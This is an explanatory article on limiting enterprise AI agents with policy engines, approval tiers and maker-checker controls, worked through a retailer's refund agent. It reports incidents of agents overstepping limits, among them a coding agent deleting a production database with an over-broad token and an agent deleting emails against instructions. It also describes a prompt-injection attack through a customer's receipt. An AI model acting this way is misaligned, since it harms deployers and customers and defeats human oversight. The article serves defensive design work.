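# Policy limits, approval steps and maker-checker controls for enterprise AI agents

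## What an enterprise agent does and which controls limit it

An enterprise AI agent is software that works on a company's own records and accounts, using a language model to choose steps towards a goal and carry them out by calling tools. A tool is any operation that the company's software offers to the model, such as looking up an order, editing a customer's address, sending an email or refunding a card payment. Companies run such agents in customer support, sales, personnel and IT. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, includes 13 enterprise products, eight of which act by updating records in customer databases and similar systems.

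An agent with access to the payment system may pay a customer by mistake before anyone reads the conversation, whereas a chatbot that gives wrong advice about returns leaves time for someone to notice. Companies now limit agents with the controls they have long used for human clerks: spending limits, a supervisor's signature, and the banking rule that whoever prepares a payment may not release it.

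### From the model's proposal to the payment

A retailer's agent might handle 1,000 refund requests a day, of which 900 average $40, 80 average $250 and 20 average $2,000. The small refunds total $36,000, the middle group $20,000 and the large ones $40,000, so 2% of the requests account for about 42% of the money. The retailer is the agent's deployer, the organisation that puts it to work and chooses its settings. The employee who configured it is its builder.

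In one of the 20 large requests, a customer writes that a $2,000 camera arrived broken and is on its way back to the warehouse.

1. The retailer's software sends the message to the model, together with a list of the available tools and the parameters each one takes.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and fills in its parameters. Here it asks for the order record. The software runs the lookup and returns the result.
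3. The model produces a second tool call: issue a refund, for this order, of $2,000, because of damage.
4. The software reads the operation and the parameters out of that request and passes them to the payment system.
5. The payment system moves the money and records the refund. This is a write action, a tool call that changes something outside the agent.
6. The software reports the outcome to the model, which either proposes another step or finishes.

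Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." At the end of step 3, the refund is a few lines of text containing an identifier, a tool name and some values, and no money has moved. To prevent a refund rather than help recover it, a control has to act after that text is produced and before step 5. The retailer's own software usually runs between those two points. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the deployer's software normally receives the request only after the operation has run.

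### What can go wrong in between

The most obvious failure is a mistaken decision. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* describes a hypothetical agent that reads a complaint, interprets the returns policy, issues a refund and closes the case in seconds. Every step works as built, but the finance department later finds that the purchase fell outside the refund window and that the customer never sent the item back.

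An agent can also misread what its deployer wants. ITWeb gives the example of "Resolve customer complaints quickly", an objective that sounds reasonable but doesn't specify whether to explain the policy, offer a replacement or pay. An agent that pays every customer who complains has arguably followed it.

Hostile text can also mislead an agent. The camera's owner might attach a receipt containing an instruction for the model to refund the full price to a different card. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's attachment as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell commands from data. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, concludes that a deployer should treat the model as an untrusted party.

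In the last kind of failure, the agent exceeds what it was allowed to do in order to complete its task, even without an attacker or an ambiguous policy. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, ran into a credentials problem while working in a test environment. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that it used an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but carried broad rights at the company's hosting provider. One call deleted the live database and the backups on the same storage volume. These kinds of failure can overlap. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent had also misinterpreted a command to clean up unused resources.

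SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents acted outside the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. That rate applies to the study's tasks, and a refund agent with three tools may overstep much more or less often. But it is far too high for a deployer to assume that an agent will stay within its authority.

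### Telling the model and checking the call

One of the PocketOS agent's written rules forbade destructive or irreversible commands in git, a system for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Business Today reproduces the rule from the agent's own account of the incident. The deletion went through the hosting provider's interface, not git, so a literal reader could argue that the rule did not apply, though any human engineer would have seen that it did. The company's founder, Jer Crane, concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing," as quoted in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. A system prompt is the standing text that a builder places in front of every conversation.

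An agent can also lose an instruction partway through a task. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On the much larger real inbox, the software condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory, which appears to have removed the rule about waiting, and the agent began deleting. According to SmarterArticles, Yue could not stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer. When asked afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it, but that reply is poor evidence of what caused the deletion because it is also generated text.

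The retailer can put the rule "never refund more than $500 without approval" in two places. In the system prompt, the rule is an instruction. It makes the model less likely to propose a forbidden refund, but a long conversation, an attachment crafted to mislead the model, or a simple error can defeat it. The retailer can instead enforce the rule with separate software that checks the amount in each refund call and blocks any call above $500. The model can still propose a larger refund, but the payment system never receives the call.

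AWS argues for the second arrangement on the ground that a deployer cannot trust the model's plan and so cannot rely on the model to enforce its own limits. AWS sells a product that enforces such limits, but its argument follows from the tool-call sequence, in which the model can only output requests. Financial supervisors have taken up a similar idea. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a proposed framework that covers, among other things, how firms assess an agent's proposed actions before execution, though Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is not regulatory guidance.

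An enforcement check covers only the calls that pass through it, and the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had intended for its task. A check also tests only the conditions written into the rule, so a $500 refund limit allows a $40 refund for an item the customer hasn't returned.

### Four controls

The controls that deployers use differ in what they decide and in who does the deciding.

| Control | What it decides | Who decides | When |
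|---|---|---|---|
| Policy limits | Whether the rules permit this action with these parameters | Software, applying rules that people wrote earlier | At each tool call that reaches the check |
| Human-in-the-loop review | Whether this particular case should go ahead | A person | Before the action takes effect |
| Confirmation gate | Whether this one tool call runs | The user or another designated person | After the proposal, before execution |
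| Maker-checker | Who may approve the transaction | The organisation, through the roles it assigns; a second person then approves | Between preparation and release |

A policy is a rule, set by the organisation, that states which actions an agent may take and under what conditions. Deployers commonly enforce policies by sending the agent's tool calls through a gateway, which passes each call to a policy engine. The engine is ordinary software, separate from the model, that compares the proposed action with the policy and returns allow or deny. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a product whose rules can refer to the user's identity, the tool, the values in the call and what has already happened in the session. Its engine is default-deny, meaning that it refuses an action unless some policy permits it.

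Human-in-the-loop review is the broadest of the four terms and covers any arrangement in which a person must decide before the agent's action takes effect. The triggers for review vary a good deal. In a refund example from *Configure a Human-in-the-Loop policy*, by the business-software company Creatio, a second language model reads each reply the agent drafts and holds it for a supervisor if the reply offers a refund, discount or compensation. The second model can miss a case. The hold also applies to the message to the customer, while a payment is a separate tool call, so holding the message does not by itself stop the payment.

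A confirmation gate pauses an agent before a specific action so that the user or another person can allow or refuse it. In Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation*, the builder lists the tools that need approval, and the agent stops when it calls any of them. If the person refuses, or nobody answers in time, the agent receives a refusal and the tool does not run. The builder also chooses who answers. One option is the person chatting with the agent, which makes sense when an employee is using it to send an email. With a refund agent that talks to the public, that person is the customer, who benefits from the refund and can be expected to approve it.

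Maker-checker closes that hole by barring whoever prepares a transaction from approving it. Kayhan (2024), in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, explains the bank version to Citi's business customers. One person creates the payment and a second checks and releases it, which improves the chance of catching typing errors, scams, stolen passwords and dishonest staff. A related control in the US government's security catalogue, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised individuals to approve a command before it executes. When an agent prepares the transaction, the checker is the first person to look at it, whereas the bank version relies on two people.

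### The camera refund under all four

Suppose the retailer lets its agent refund up to $500 without approval and bars all refunds more than 90 days after the order. The $500 limit comes from the refund example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. The agent proposes a $2,000 refund for the camera. The gateway intercepts the call, and the policy engine checks the 90-day rule first. If the order were four months old, the engine would refuse the refund without anyone having to review it. The order is three weeks old, so the engine checks the amount next. It refuses any refund above $500 unless the session holds a recorded approval for it.

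The confirmation gate now sends a request to the support team with the amount, the order and the agent's reason. Under the maker-checker rule, neither the customer nor a support employee who asked the agent to prepare this refund may approve or refuse it. That employee counts as the maker even though software filled in the form. For the human review, a supervisor with no part in the case opens the request and asks the warehouse whether the camera has come back, which neither the $500 rule nor the 90-day rule can check. If the camera is there, the supervisor approves the request, the engine finds the approval, and the payment system issues the refund. If the parcel did not contain the camera, the supervisor refuses and the $2,000 is not paid.

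Each control compensates for a weakness in another. The hostile receipt might well cause the model to propose a refund, but that would not raise the limit. The supervisor can catch a false claim that satisfies every written rule, and has some chance of reading each request properly because only about 20 a day need approval. AWS warns that relying on human approval as the main control leads to approval fatigue, and reviewing 1,000 requests a day would probably cause it. The drawback of sending the supervisor so few requests is that the 900 small refunds are checked only against the policy limits.

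### How much is left to the person

How often a person steps in is a choice that the designer of an agent makes. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the role left to the user. With a support employee of the retailer as the user, they look like this:

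- **Level 1, operator.** The employee works through the requests and calls on the agent to find an order or draft a reply.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** Employee and agent plan together and divide the work, and the employee can take over any case.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and leads. It asks for the employee's knowledge and preferences, for instance whether a long-standing customer deserves an exception, but the employee may have no way to take the case over directly.
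- **Level 4, approver.** The agent turns to the employee only when it cannot continue, lacks a password or needs a signature for a consequential action.
- **Level 5, observer.** The employee can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

The employee takes the user's place here because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. For a refund, that is the customer, who is the wrong person to supervise the retailer's money. The role names can also be confusing, because *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a different scale in which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI's role rather than the user's, so the same word can refer to opposite arrangements.

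On this scale, the camera refund belongs to level 4. If the retailer removed the approval requirement but kept the same model and tools, the agent would move to level 5 without becoming more capable. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep level 4 approvers, who see only occasional requests, from approving them without reading them.

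A deployer may also misjudge the level of the agent it has bought. Staufer and colleagues, using public documentation available at the end of 2025, found that enterprise agents run at levels 1 to 2 while a builder is designing them and often at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. During design, the builder chooses triggers and actions and watches the output. After deployment, a new email or a changed database entry can start the agent in the background with no user present. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, require approval for their actions by default when a builder creates them, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. A builder at the retailer who approved every test refund by hand would have learned little about how the same agent behaves when a returns form starts it overnight and no user is there to answer its prompts.

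## Deciding which actions need approval

A deployer begins by listing the agent's write actions, since an action missing from the list gets neither a rule nor a reviewer. The retailer's agent has tools to look up orders, issue refunds and email customers. The lookup stays off the list because it changes nothing outside the agent. The refund tool counts as two actions because one of its parameters is the destination card. Refunding the card used for the purchase is routine, while refunding a different card is the attack attempted through the hostile receipt. The email tool also counts as two actions, because promising a refund and refusing one carry different risks.

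A list drawn only from the agent's intended tools can miss actions that its credentials allow. The PocketOS agent's access token allowed the database deletion, which would not have been on a list of its expected tasks. The retailer should also check what its agent's credentials allow at the payment provider and in the customer database.

### Sorting the list

For each action, the retailer can then ask whether it can undo the action, how much money is at stake, who outside the company a mistake would hurt, and whether the action creates or removes a legal right or duty.

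| Write action | Can the retailer undo it? | Money at stake | Who outside bears a mistake | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the original card | Only by recovering the money from the customer | $40 to $2,000 on average | Usually nobody, if the refund is too generous | Settles the customer's claim |
| Refund to a different card | Rarely, once a stranger has the money | The same | The real customer, who is still unpaid | The retailer may owe the refund again |
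| Email promising a refund | Partly, since the customer has already read it | The sum promised | The customer, if no refund follows | May bind the retailer |
| Email refusing a refund | Yes, if somebody notices | The customer's money | The customer | May deny a legal right to a remedy |

Reversibility is easy to misjudge. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the company. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse once it triggers an obligation such as a contract or a sale.

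In one of IMDA's case studies, the enterprise software company Dayos scored its IT-support tickets on the severity of a mistake, its reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, and its agent handles them without an engineer. But this classification overlooks harm that a second reset can't undo, such as an impostor copying files after the first reset let them in.

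Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. A Claude model made those classifications without access to what happened downstream in customers' systems. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file many times. An agent that makes payments and sends messages will have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

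A list sorted by money can also miss harm to people who are neither the user nor the deployer. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an assistant that booked the gym classes its user had asked for, but outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

### AWS's tiers and Singapore's checkpoints

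AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* belongs to the Agentic AI Lens, AWS's design guidance for agent systems. It sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility:

- **Autonomous:** low-risk, reversible actions run without anyone's involvement.
- **Notify:** medium-risk actions go ahead, and an operator knows about them.
- **Approve:** high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval.

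The middle tier gives someone a chance to react to an action but does not delay it. It would suit refunds that the retailer can still cancel for a few hours, but would offer little protection for refunds that reach the customer immediately.

The Lens is inconsistent about which actions an agent can take without approval. Its security guidance, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sets a baseline that lets only read-only operations run alone. Low-risk writes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, data deletion and external communications need stricter approval. Under the three tiers, a retailer could treat a $40 refund as low-risk and let it run without approval, at least if it could recover the money. Under the security baseline, it would have to send all 1,000 daily refunds, and the emails, to a person. The security guidance relaxes this baseline by letting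 a reviewer approve a narrow pattern of routine operations in advance.

IMDA says organisations should require approval at checkpoints that include high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare, and irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, outgoing messages and payments. It also lists atypical behaviour and actions that go beyond limits users set for themselves.

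IMDA's list is close to AWS's security baseline on payments because it gives no minimum amount. But elsewhere the framework describes a lightly supervised agent that needs approval only for payments above a predefined sum, which a retailer could cite to support setting a threshold.

Unlike the three AWS tiers, the atypical category can flag a low-risk action because it is unusual. A single $40 refund is low-risk, but the tenth to the same customer in a week deserves review. AWS's security guidance similarly combines the type of action with signals such as frequency, time of day and recent anomalies. IMDA's user-set limits are of little use here because the refund agent's user is the customer.

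Dayos also has a tier, missing from AWS's three, for actions the agent may never take. About 60% of its tickets run automatically, 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and permission changes. A default-deny policy engine has the same effect without a separate tier, because it blocks any action nobody has permitted. The retailer could put refunds to a different card in this tier and would lose little by having an employee handle them from start to finish.

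### Keeping the model out of the classification

AWS argues in its security guidance that a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request must not set the tier for a tool call. Suppose the retailer had a second model read the whole conversation and rate the refund's risk. That model would also read the text hidden in the receipt. If the text described the claim as a routine return that a supervisor had already checked, it could mislead both the agent and the second model.

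AWS wants the authoritative decision to come from deterministic logic, such as a policy engine's fixed rules, which always give the same answer for the same inputs. For a refund, the inputs are the amount and the card in the tool call, not the wording of the receipt. An attacker who managed to get a smaller amount into the call would receive only that amount.

Fixed rules cannot detect that a customer's story contradicts itself, so a model still has some use. AWS accepts the model's rating as an optional input that the deterministic layer checks again. A cautious retailer would let the model move a refund up into the approval tier but never down to a lower one. IMDA also prefers deterministic limits but accepts that models can do better where a risk is hard to define in rules, as with harmful content. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies, gives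 models a larger role. It recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. AWS's objection applies to those approving agents too if they all read the same receipt.

ASD advises that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Experiments support this advice. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gave eight models decisions taken from real records, such as loan applications and hotel bookings, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, reached that point only at about 91%. Without the accuracy statement, the models overestimated their own accuracy in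 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1% by telling it that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking and giving it more room to reason. Extra training made a small open model nearly perfect, but its score dropped to about 84% without the accuracy statement, which a refund agent wouldn't have. Newer models may do better, but a deployer would still have to test each one, and retest after every upgrade, before relying on it to decide when to ask. An agent's own questions are a useful addition to the fixed triggers.

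### When a review pays for itself

The tiers don't specify the amount that separates a small refund from a large one, but a short calculation can. Let p be the agent's error rate, L the loss from one error, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review.

Without review, the expected loss on each action is p × L. With review, the retailer pays c every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is therefore cheaper when

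c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

and subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves

**p × L × d > c**

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads figures from financial documents. An earlier rule for inspecting machinery uses similar reasoning. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections*, a letter in an operations-research journal, bases that rule on the penalty for a failure and the chance that an inspection detects it.

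Suppose the refund agent makes a mistake in 2% of cases, the reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, and each review takes three minutes of an employee's time, which costs $3. If a mistaken refund loses the whole amount, the break-even refund is $3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8), or $187.50. A review prevents an average loss of 64 cents on a $40 refund, $4 on a $250 refund, and $32 on a $2,000 refund. The retailer should therefore review the 80 middle refunds and the 20 large ones.

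| Refunds reviewed each day | Staff time | Cost of reviews | Expected loss remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | $0 | $1,920 | $1,920 |
| The 20 large ones | 1 hour | $60 | $1,280 | $1,340 |
| The 100 above $187.50 | 5 hours | $300 | $960 | $1,260 |
| All 1,000 | 50 hours | $3,000 | $384 | $3,384 |

Reviewing every action costs more than leaving the agent unsupervised. The $500 limit is too high for this retailer, but lowering it to $187.50 saves only about $80 a day.

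That saving depends heavily on the assumptions. If reviewers catch 60% of mistakes instead of 80%, the break-even refund rises to $250 and reviewing the middle group barely pays. If they still catch 80% but each review costs $5, the break-even is $312.50 and reviewing the middle group no longer pays. The cost could easily rise that far at busy times. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer whose time becomes more expensive as work piles up, and finds that the reviewer then checks only the drafts that look riskiest. Reviewing the large refunds pays even if the reviewer catches only one mistake in ten. Reviewing $40 refunds would pay only if the agent's error rate on them exceeded about 9%.

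Weaker reviewers make fewer reviews worthwhile under the break-even rule, but a company that has to meet a fixed reliability target must send more cases to review when its reviewers are weaker. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of enterprise agents, calculated how many cases must go to a person for the whole system to reach a reliability target. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%.

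### Losses outside the formula

The break-even rule treats every mistake as separate. But if the retailer changed its returns policy and the agent kept applying the old one, it could repeat the same mistake in hundreds of small refunds in a day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a related problem, in which harm grows with the share of unreviewed actions because errors spread from one action to the next. In one of its examples, the harm from an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it. Under the break-even rule, the company would review nothing, but reviewing about a fifth of the actions is cheapest. The numbers are illustrative, but they support checking a sample of the 900 small refunds issued each day. Dayos audits a selection of its automated tickets every two weeks. The refund agent would issue about 12,600 small refunds in that time, so the retailer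 should sample daily.

The formula works poorly for rare catastrophes. Suppose one action in 100,000 destroyed a database worth $200,000. A reviewer who caught 80% of such errors would prevent an average loss of $1.60 per action, which is less than the $3 cost of the review. But a small company that loses its only database cannot spread that loss over 100,000 actions, and nobody can tell from a few months of logs whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in 5,000. ASD advises operators to require human approval before any high-impact action, and to hold log-deletion requests until a person has reviewed them.

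The $3 also excludes the harm that review does to honest customers. Some will wait over a weekend for a refund that the agent got right, and a reviewer will sometimes refuse a valid claim.

L is the deployer's loss, so it may not include harm to other people. If the agent wrongly refuses the camera refund, the retailer keeps $2,000 that belongs to the customer, so by this arithmetic no refusal is worth reviewing. Penalties can give a deployer a financial reason to catch mistakes that would otherwise hurt only other people. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* notes that a family can lose its benefits because of a bad decision, and that US states face financial sanctions when their error rate in the federal food-assistance programme exceeds 6%.

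Some decisions need a person involved, regardless of cost. EU data-protection law, for example, restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A lender will face this restriction more often than a camera shop, but both should have a lawyer mark such actions on the list before anyone calculates a threshold.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines a money limit with triggers of this kind. Its agent escalates if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. The retailer can use the same structure, add triggers for legal effect and harm to outsiders, and leave out the confidence test unless it has measured how reliable its own model's confidence estimates are. It cannot apply the irreversibility trigger literally, because that would put all 1,000 refunds back in the approval queue. Small refunds go through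 without approval, even when they cannot be reversed, because the retailer can afford to lose the money.

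## Writing action limits as rules

An employee told to "refund up to $500 without approval" will assume which card the money goes to, whether exactly $500 is allowed, and whether three refunds to one customer count separately. A policy engine makes no such assumptions, so whoever writes the rule has to settle each point using data available to the engine. The examples here keep the original $500 limit, although the retailer's review costs suggested a limit of $187.50.

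### A refund limit in Cedar

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, takes its rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for stating who may do what. In AWS's refund example, only a user called John may process refunds, and only up to a limit. From top to bottom, the rule consists of these parts:

1. `permit(` opens a rule that allows something. A rule that blocks something opens with `forbid(`.
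2. `principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser` states who is asking. The principal must be a user who signed in and received a login token.
3. `action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund"` names one operation of one tool. Looking up an order or sending an email needs a rule of its own.
4. `resource == AgentCore::Gateway::` is followed by the address of the gateway to which the rule applies.
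5. `when {` opens the conditions. The first two check that the login token contains a username and that the username is John.
6. `context.input.amount < 500` reads the amount from the tool call and compares it with the limit.

AWS's *Policy Overview* shows how a rule of this form applies to a $450 refund. The gateway takes the user's identity from the login token, and the operation, order number and amount from the model's tool call. The engine checks these values against each part of the rule and allows the refund. A misled model can change the amount in the call but not the identity in the token.

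As of April 2026, AWS gave the requirement as "$500 or less", while the last condition tests for amounts below 500. The engine therefore refuses a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. Replacing `<` with `<=` would fix it. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* uses the same test but words the requirement as "less than $500", which matches. For the retailer, the error would only send some customers to a supervisor unnecessarily. The opposite error would release money without approval. A builder can catch both by testing amounts just below, exactly at, and just above each limit.

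Cedar has no floating-point numbers, the usual way for software to store fractions, so the retailer cannot write a $187.50 limit as 187.50. It can use Cedar's decimal type, which allows up to four decimal places, or have the refund tool take amounts in whole cents and set the limit to 18,750. If it switches to cents, it has to convert every limit, because a limit left at 500 would then mean $5 instead of $500.

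### How several rules combine

Cedar's engine refuses a call if any forbid rule matches it. It allows the call if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. If no rule matches, it refuses the call by default. The order of the rules makes no difference, and no rule can refer to another.

A broader permit can therefore bypass a limit written inside another permit. Suppose the retailer permits refunds up to $500, and another team later permits the same agent to use every payment tool. A $2,000 refund fails the first rule but matches the second, so the engine allows it. A separate rule forbidding refunds above $500 would block it despite the broader permit. AWS recommends forbid rules for restrictions that nobody should be able to override.

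The forbid then needs an exception for supervisor-approved refunds, or the retailer could never pay the camera's owner. Cedar's `unless` clause can provide one, but it only stops the forbid from applying. The approved $2,000 refund still needs a permit, and if the retailer's only permit covers refunds up to $500, the engine denies the refund.

### Three refunds of $400

Suppose a customer asks for three $400 refunds in one afternoon. Each is below the limit, so the rule allows all three and the customer receives $1,200. Plain Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so the same request always gets the same answer, whatever happened before. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) notes that auditing and automated analysis both rely on this property, but the property also means that Cedar can't describe sequences of actions.

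To cap the total, an engine needs a stored record of earlier refunds, a period over which to add them up, and an identifier that links them to the same customer. Dogwood, a language AWS released in summer 2026, extends Cedar with access to such a record, and AgentCore supports it. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that adds up transfers over five minutes and forbids any that would bring the total to 3,000. If each transfer is 1,000, the engine allows two in that period and refuses the third.

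The retailer could adapt that rule by extending the window to 24 hours, counting only refunds with the same customer number, and forbidding a total above $500. Because the total includes the current request, the engine would allow the first $400 refund and refuse the second. The rule would still count a customer with two accounts as two customers.

An agent can also send several calls at once. InfoQ describes AWS's example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. Counting requests is safer for the retailer, but if the payment provider rejects a refund that the engine allowed, the failed attempt still uses up part of the customer's limit.

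The larger gap is in how AgentCore stores the history. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can use history from only one session, and the software that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. If the retailer starts a session for each conversation, a customer can open three chats and collect $400 in each. The retailer could instead assign one identifier per customer. But a rule can use only the last 24 hours of history, so it can't limit refunds per week or month. Any change to the rules that use history also ends the open sessions and restarts the count.

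Other AWS limits that sound similar don't close this gap. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describe rate limits, added in August 2026, that can apply per caller. They count requests, connections and units of model text per second or minute, and they let a request through if the limiter temporarily fails. Verdict's *AWS taps Coinbase and Stripe to enable USDC micropayments for AI agents* covers a spending budget, again per session, for agents that buy web content and other services. The dollar limits in ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) cap a company's bill for using AI models. To enforce a monthly limit, the retailer needs its own refund database, which should add the new refund to the customer's total and check the result against the limit before it releases the money. The addition and the check should happen in one step, so that simultaneous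 requests can't together exceed the limit.

### Facts that the call does not contain

The retailer also bars refunds more than 90 days after the order, but a refund call may contain only an order number, a card and an amount. The order date should come from the order record. If the builder instead adds a date field to the call, the model fills it in and can enter the wrong date, either by mistake or because it was misled.

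Dogwood can supply it, because its history includes the results that tools returned. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may transfer money only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The retailer could use the same technique for both the date and the card, with a lookup tool that reports whether the order is still within the refund window. With the gateway's address shortened, the rule might look like this:

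```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Shop___look_up_order"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        output.orderId: context.input.orderId,
        output.cardId: context.input.cardId,
        output.withinRefundWindow: true
    }
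}
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

The engine allows the refund only if the agent looked up the same order within the past hour and the record showed the same card and a recent enough order date. The hostile receipt can still lead the model to name a different card, but the engine will refuse the refund because that card won't match the record. The retailer also needs a rule permitting the lookup, because a refused lookup leaves no result to check.

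Cedar's automated analysis tools do not work on rules about history, as InfoQ reports, so the retailer loses a way of checking its whole set of rules for mistakes. Plain Cedar therefore makes sense wherever the current call contains everything the rule needs.

### Having a model write the rules

A retailer with a dozen limits can write them as rules by hand. LoanLogics, which sells technology for auditing mortgages, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Companies with that many policies look for software to translate them into rules.

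In AgentCore, a builder can describe a rule in English and receive a draft in Cedar. The service compares the draft with the tools and parameters on the gateway and flags rules that are invalid, too permissive or too restrictive. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* extends this to policy documents and to limits on sequences of actions.

A policy written in English has to be precise before it is translated into a rule. AWS advises builders to name who may act, what they may do and under what conditions, and warns against sentences of the form "A or B and C". For example, a policy of refunding items that are "damaged or unopened and have a receipt" could mean that every customer needs a receipt, or that only customers with unopened items do. A translator has to choose one reading, and the resulting rule will be valid even if the company meant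 the other.

AWS Greenlight, available in preview since December 2026, drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. It then uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic that can cover every case without testing each one, to flag rules that conflict. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the logic "proves there is no chance of misinterpretation", as quoted in ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. This can be true only after the policy has been turned into a formal rule. A proof that every approved refund satisfies `amount < 500` doesn't show that the company wanted to refuse a refund of exactly $500. A language model drafts the rule, so a person still has to compare it with the policy.

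### Errors in translated rules

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often a model's drafts are defective. Their system, from October 2026, converts a written policy into rules in four steps:

1. Ordinary software splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing the conditions from a fixed list. It goes through the policy five times.
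3. Ordinary software checks every candidate against the descriptions of the available tools. It repairs or rejects the defective ones, merges duplicates, and keeps those on which a majority of the five passes agree.
4. The system writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it enforces.

Yu and colleagues ran the system on the airline and retail customer-service policies from τ²-bench, a public benchmark. The airline policy produced 79 candidates and 10 final rules, and the retail policy 53 candidates and 5 final rules. Most of the reduction came from merging the duplicates that five passes inevitably produce. But 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail ones had structural defects, meaning they named real tools but could not work as written.

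In the airline set, the model attached a confirmation requirement to eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed the customer's approval just to check a flight's status. The checking software found the error by comparing the tools in the rule with a list of tools that change data. It kept the requirement for the tools on that list and removed it from the rest.

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The software keeps a table of which tools can satisfy each condition, and used it to exempt those two from the rule. Other candidate rules checked a parameter that their tool doesn't have, or required authentication in the airline system, which has no tool for it.

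A more capable model does not remove the need for these checks. When Yu and colleagues had a frontier model do the translation, one of the rules it wrote would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools. The checks take milliseconds and use only the rule, the tool descriptions and two tables that a person prepares in advance. But they look for most defects one rule at a time, so two rules that are each sound can still block each other.

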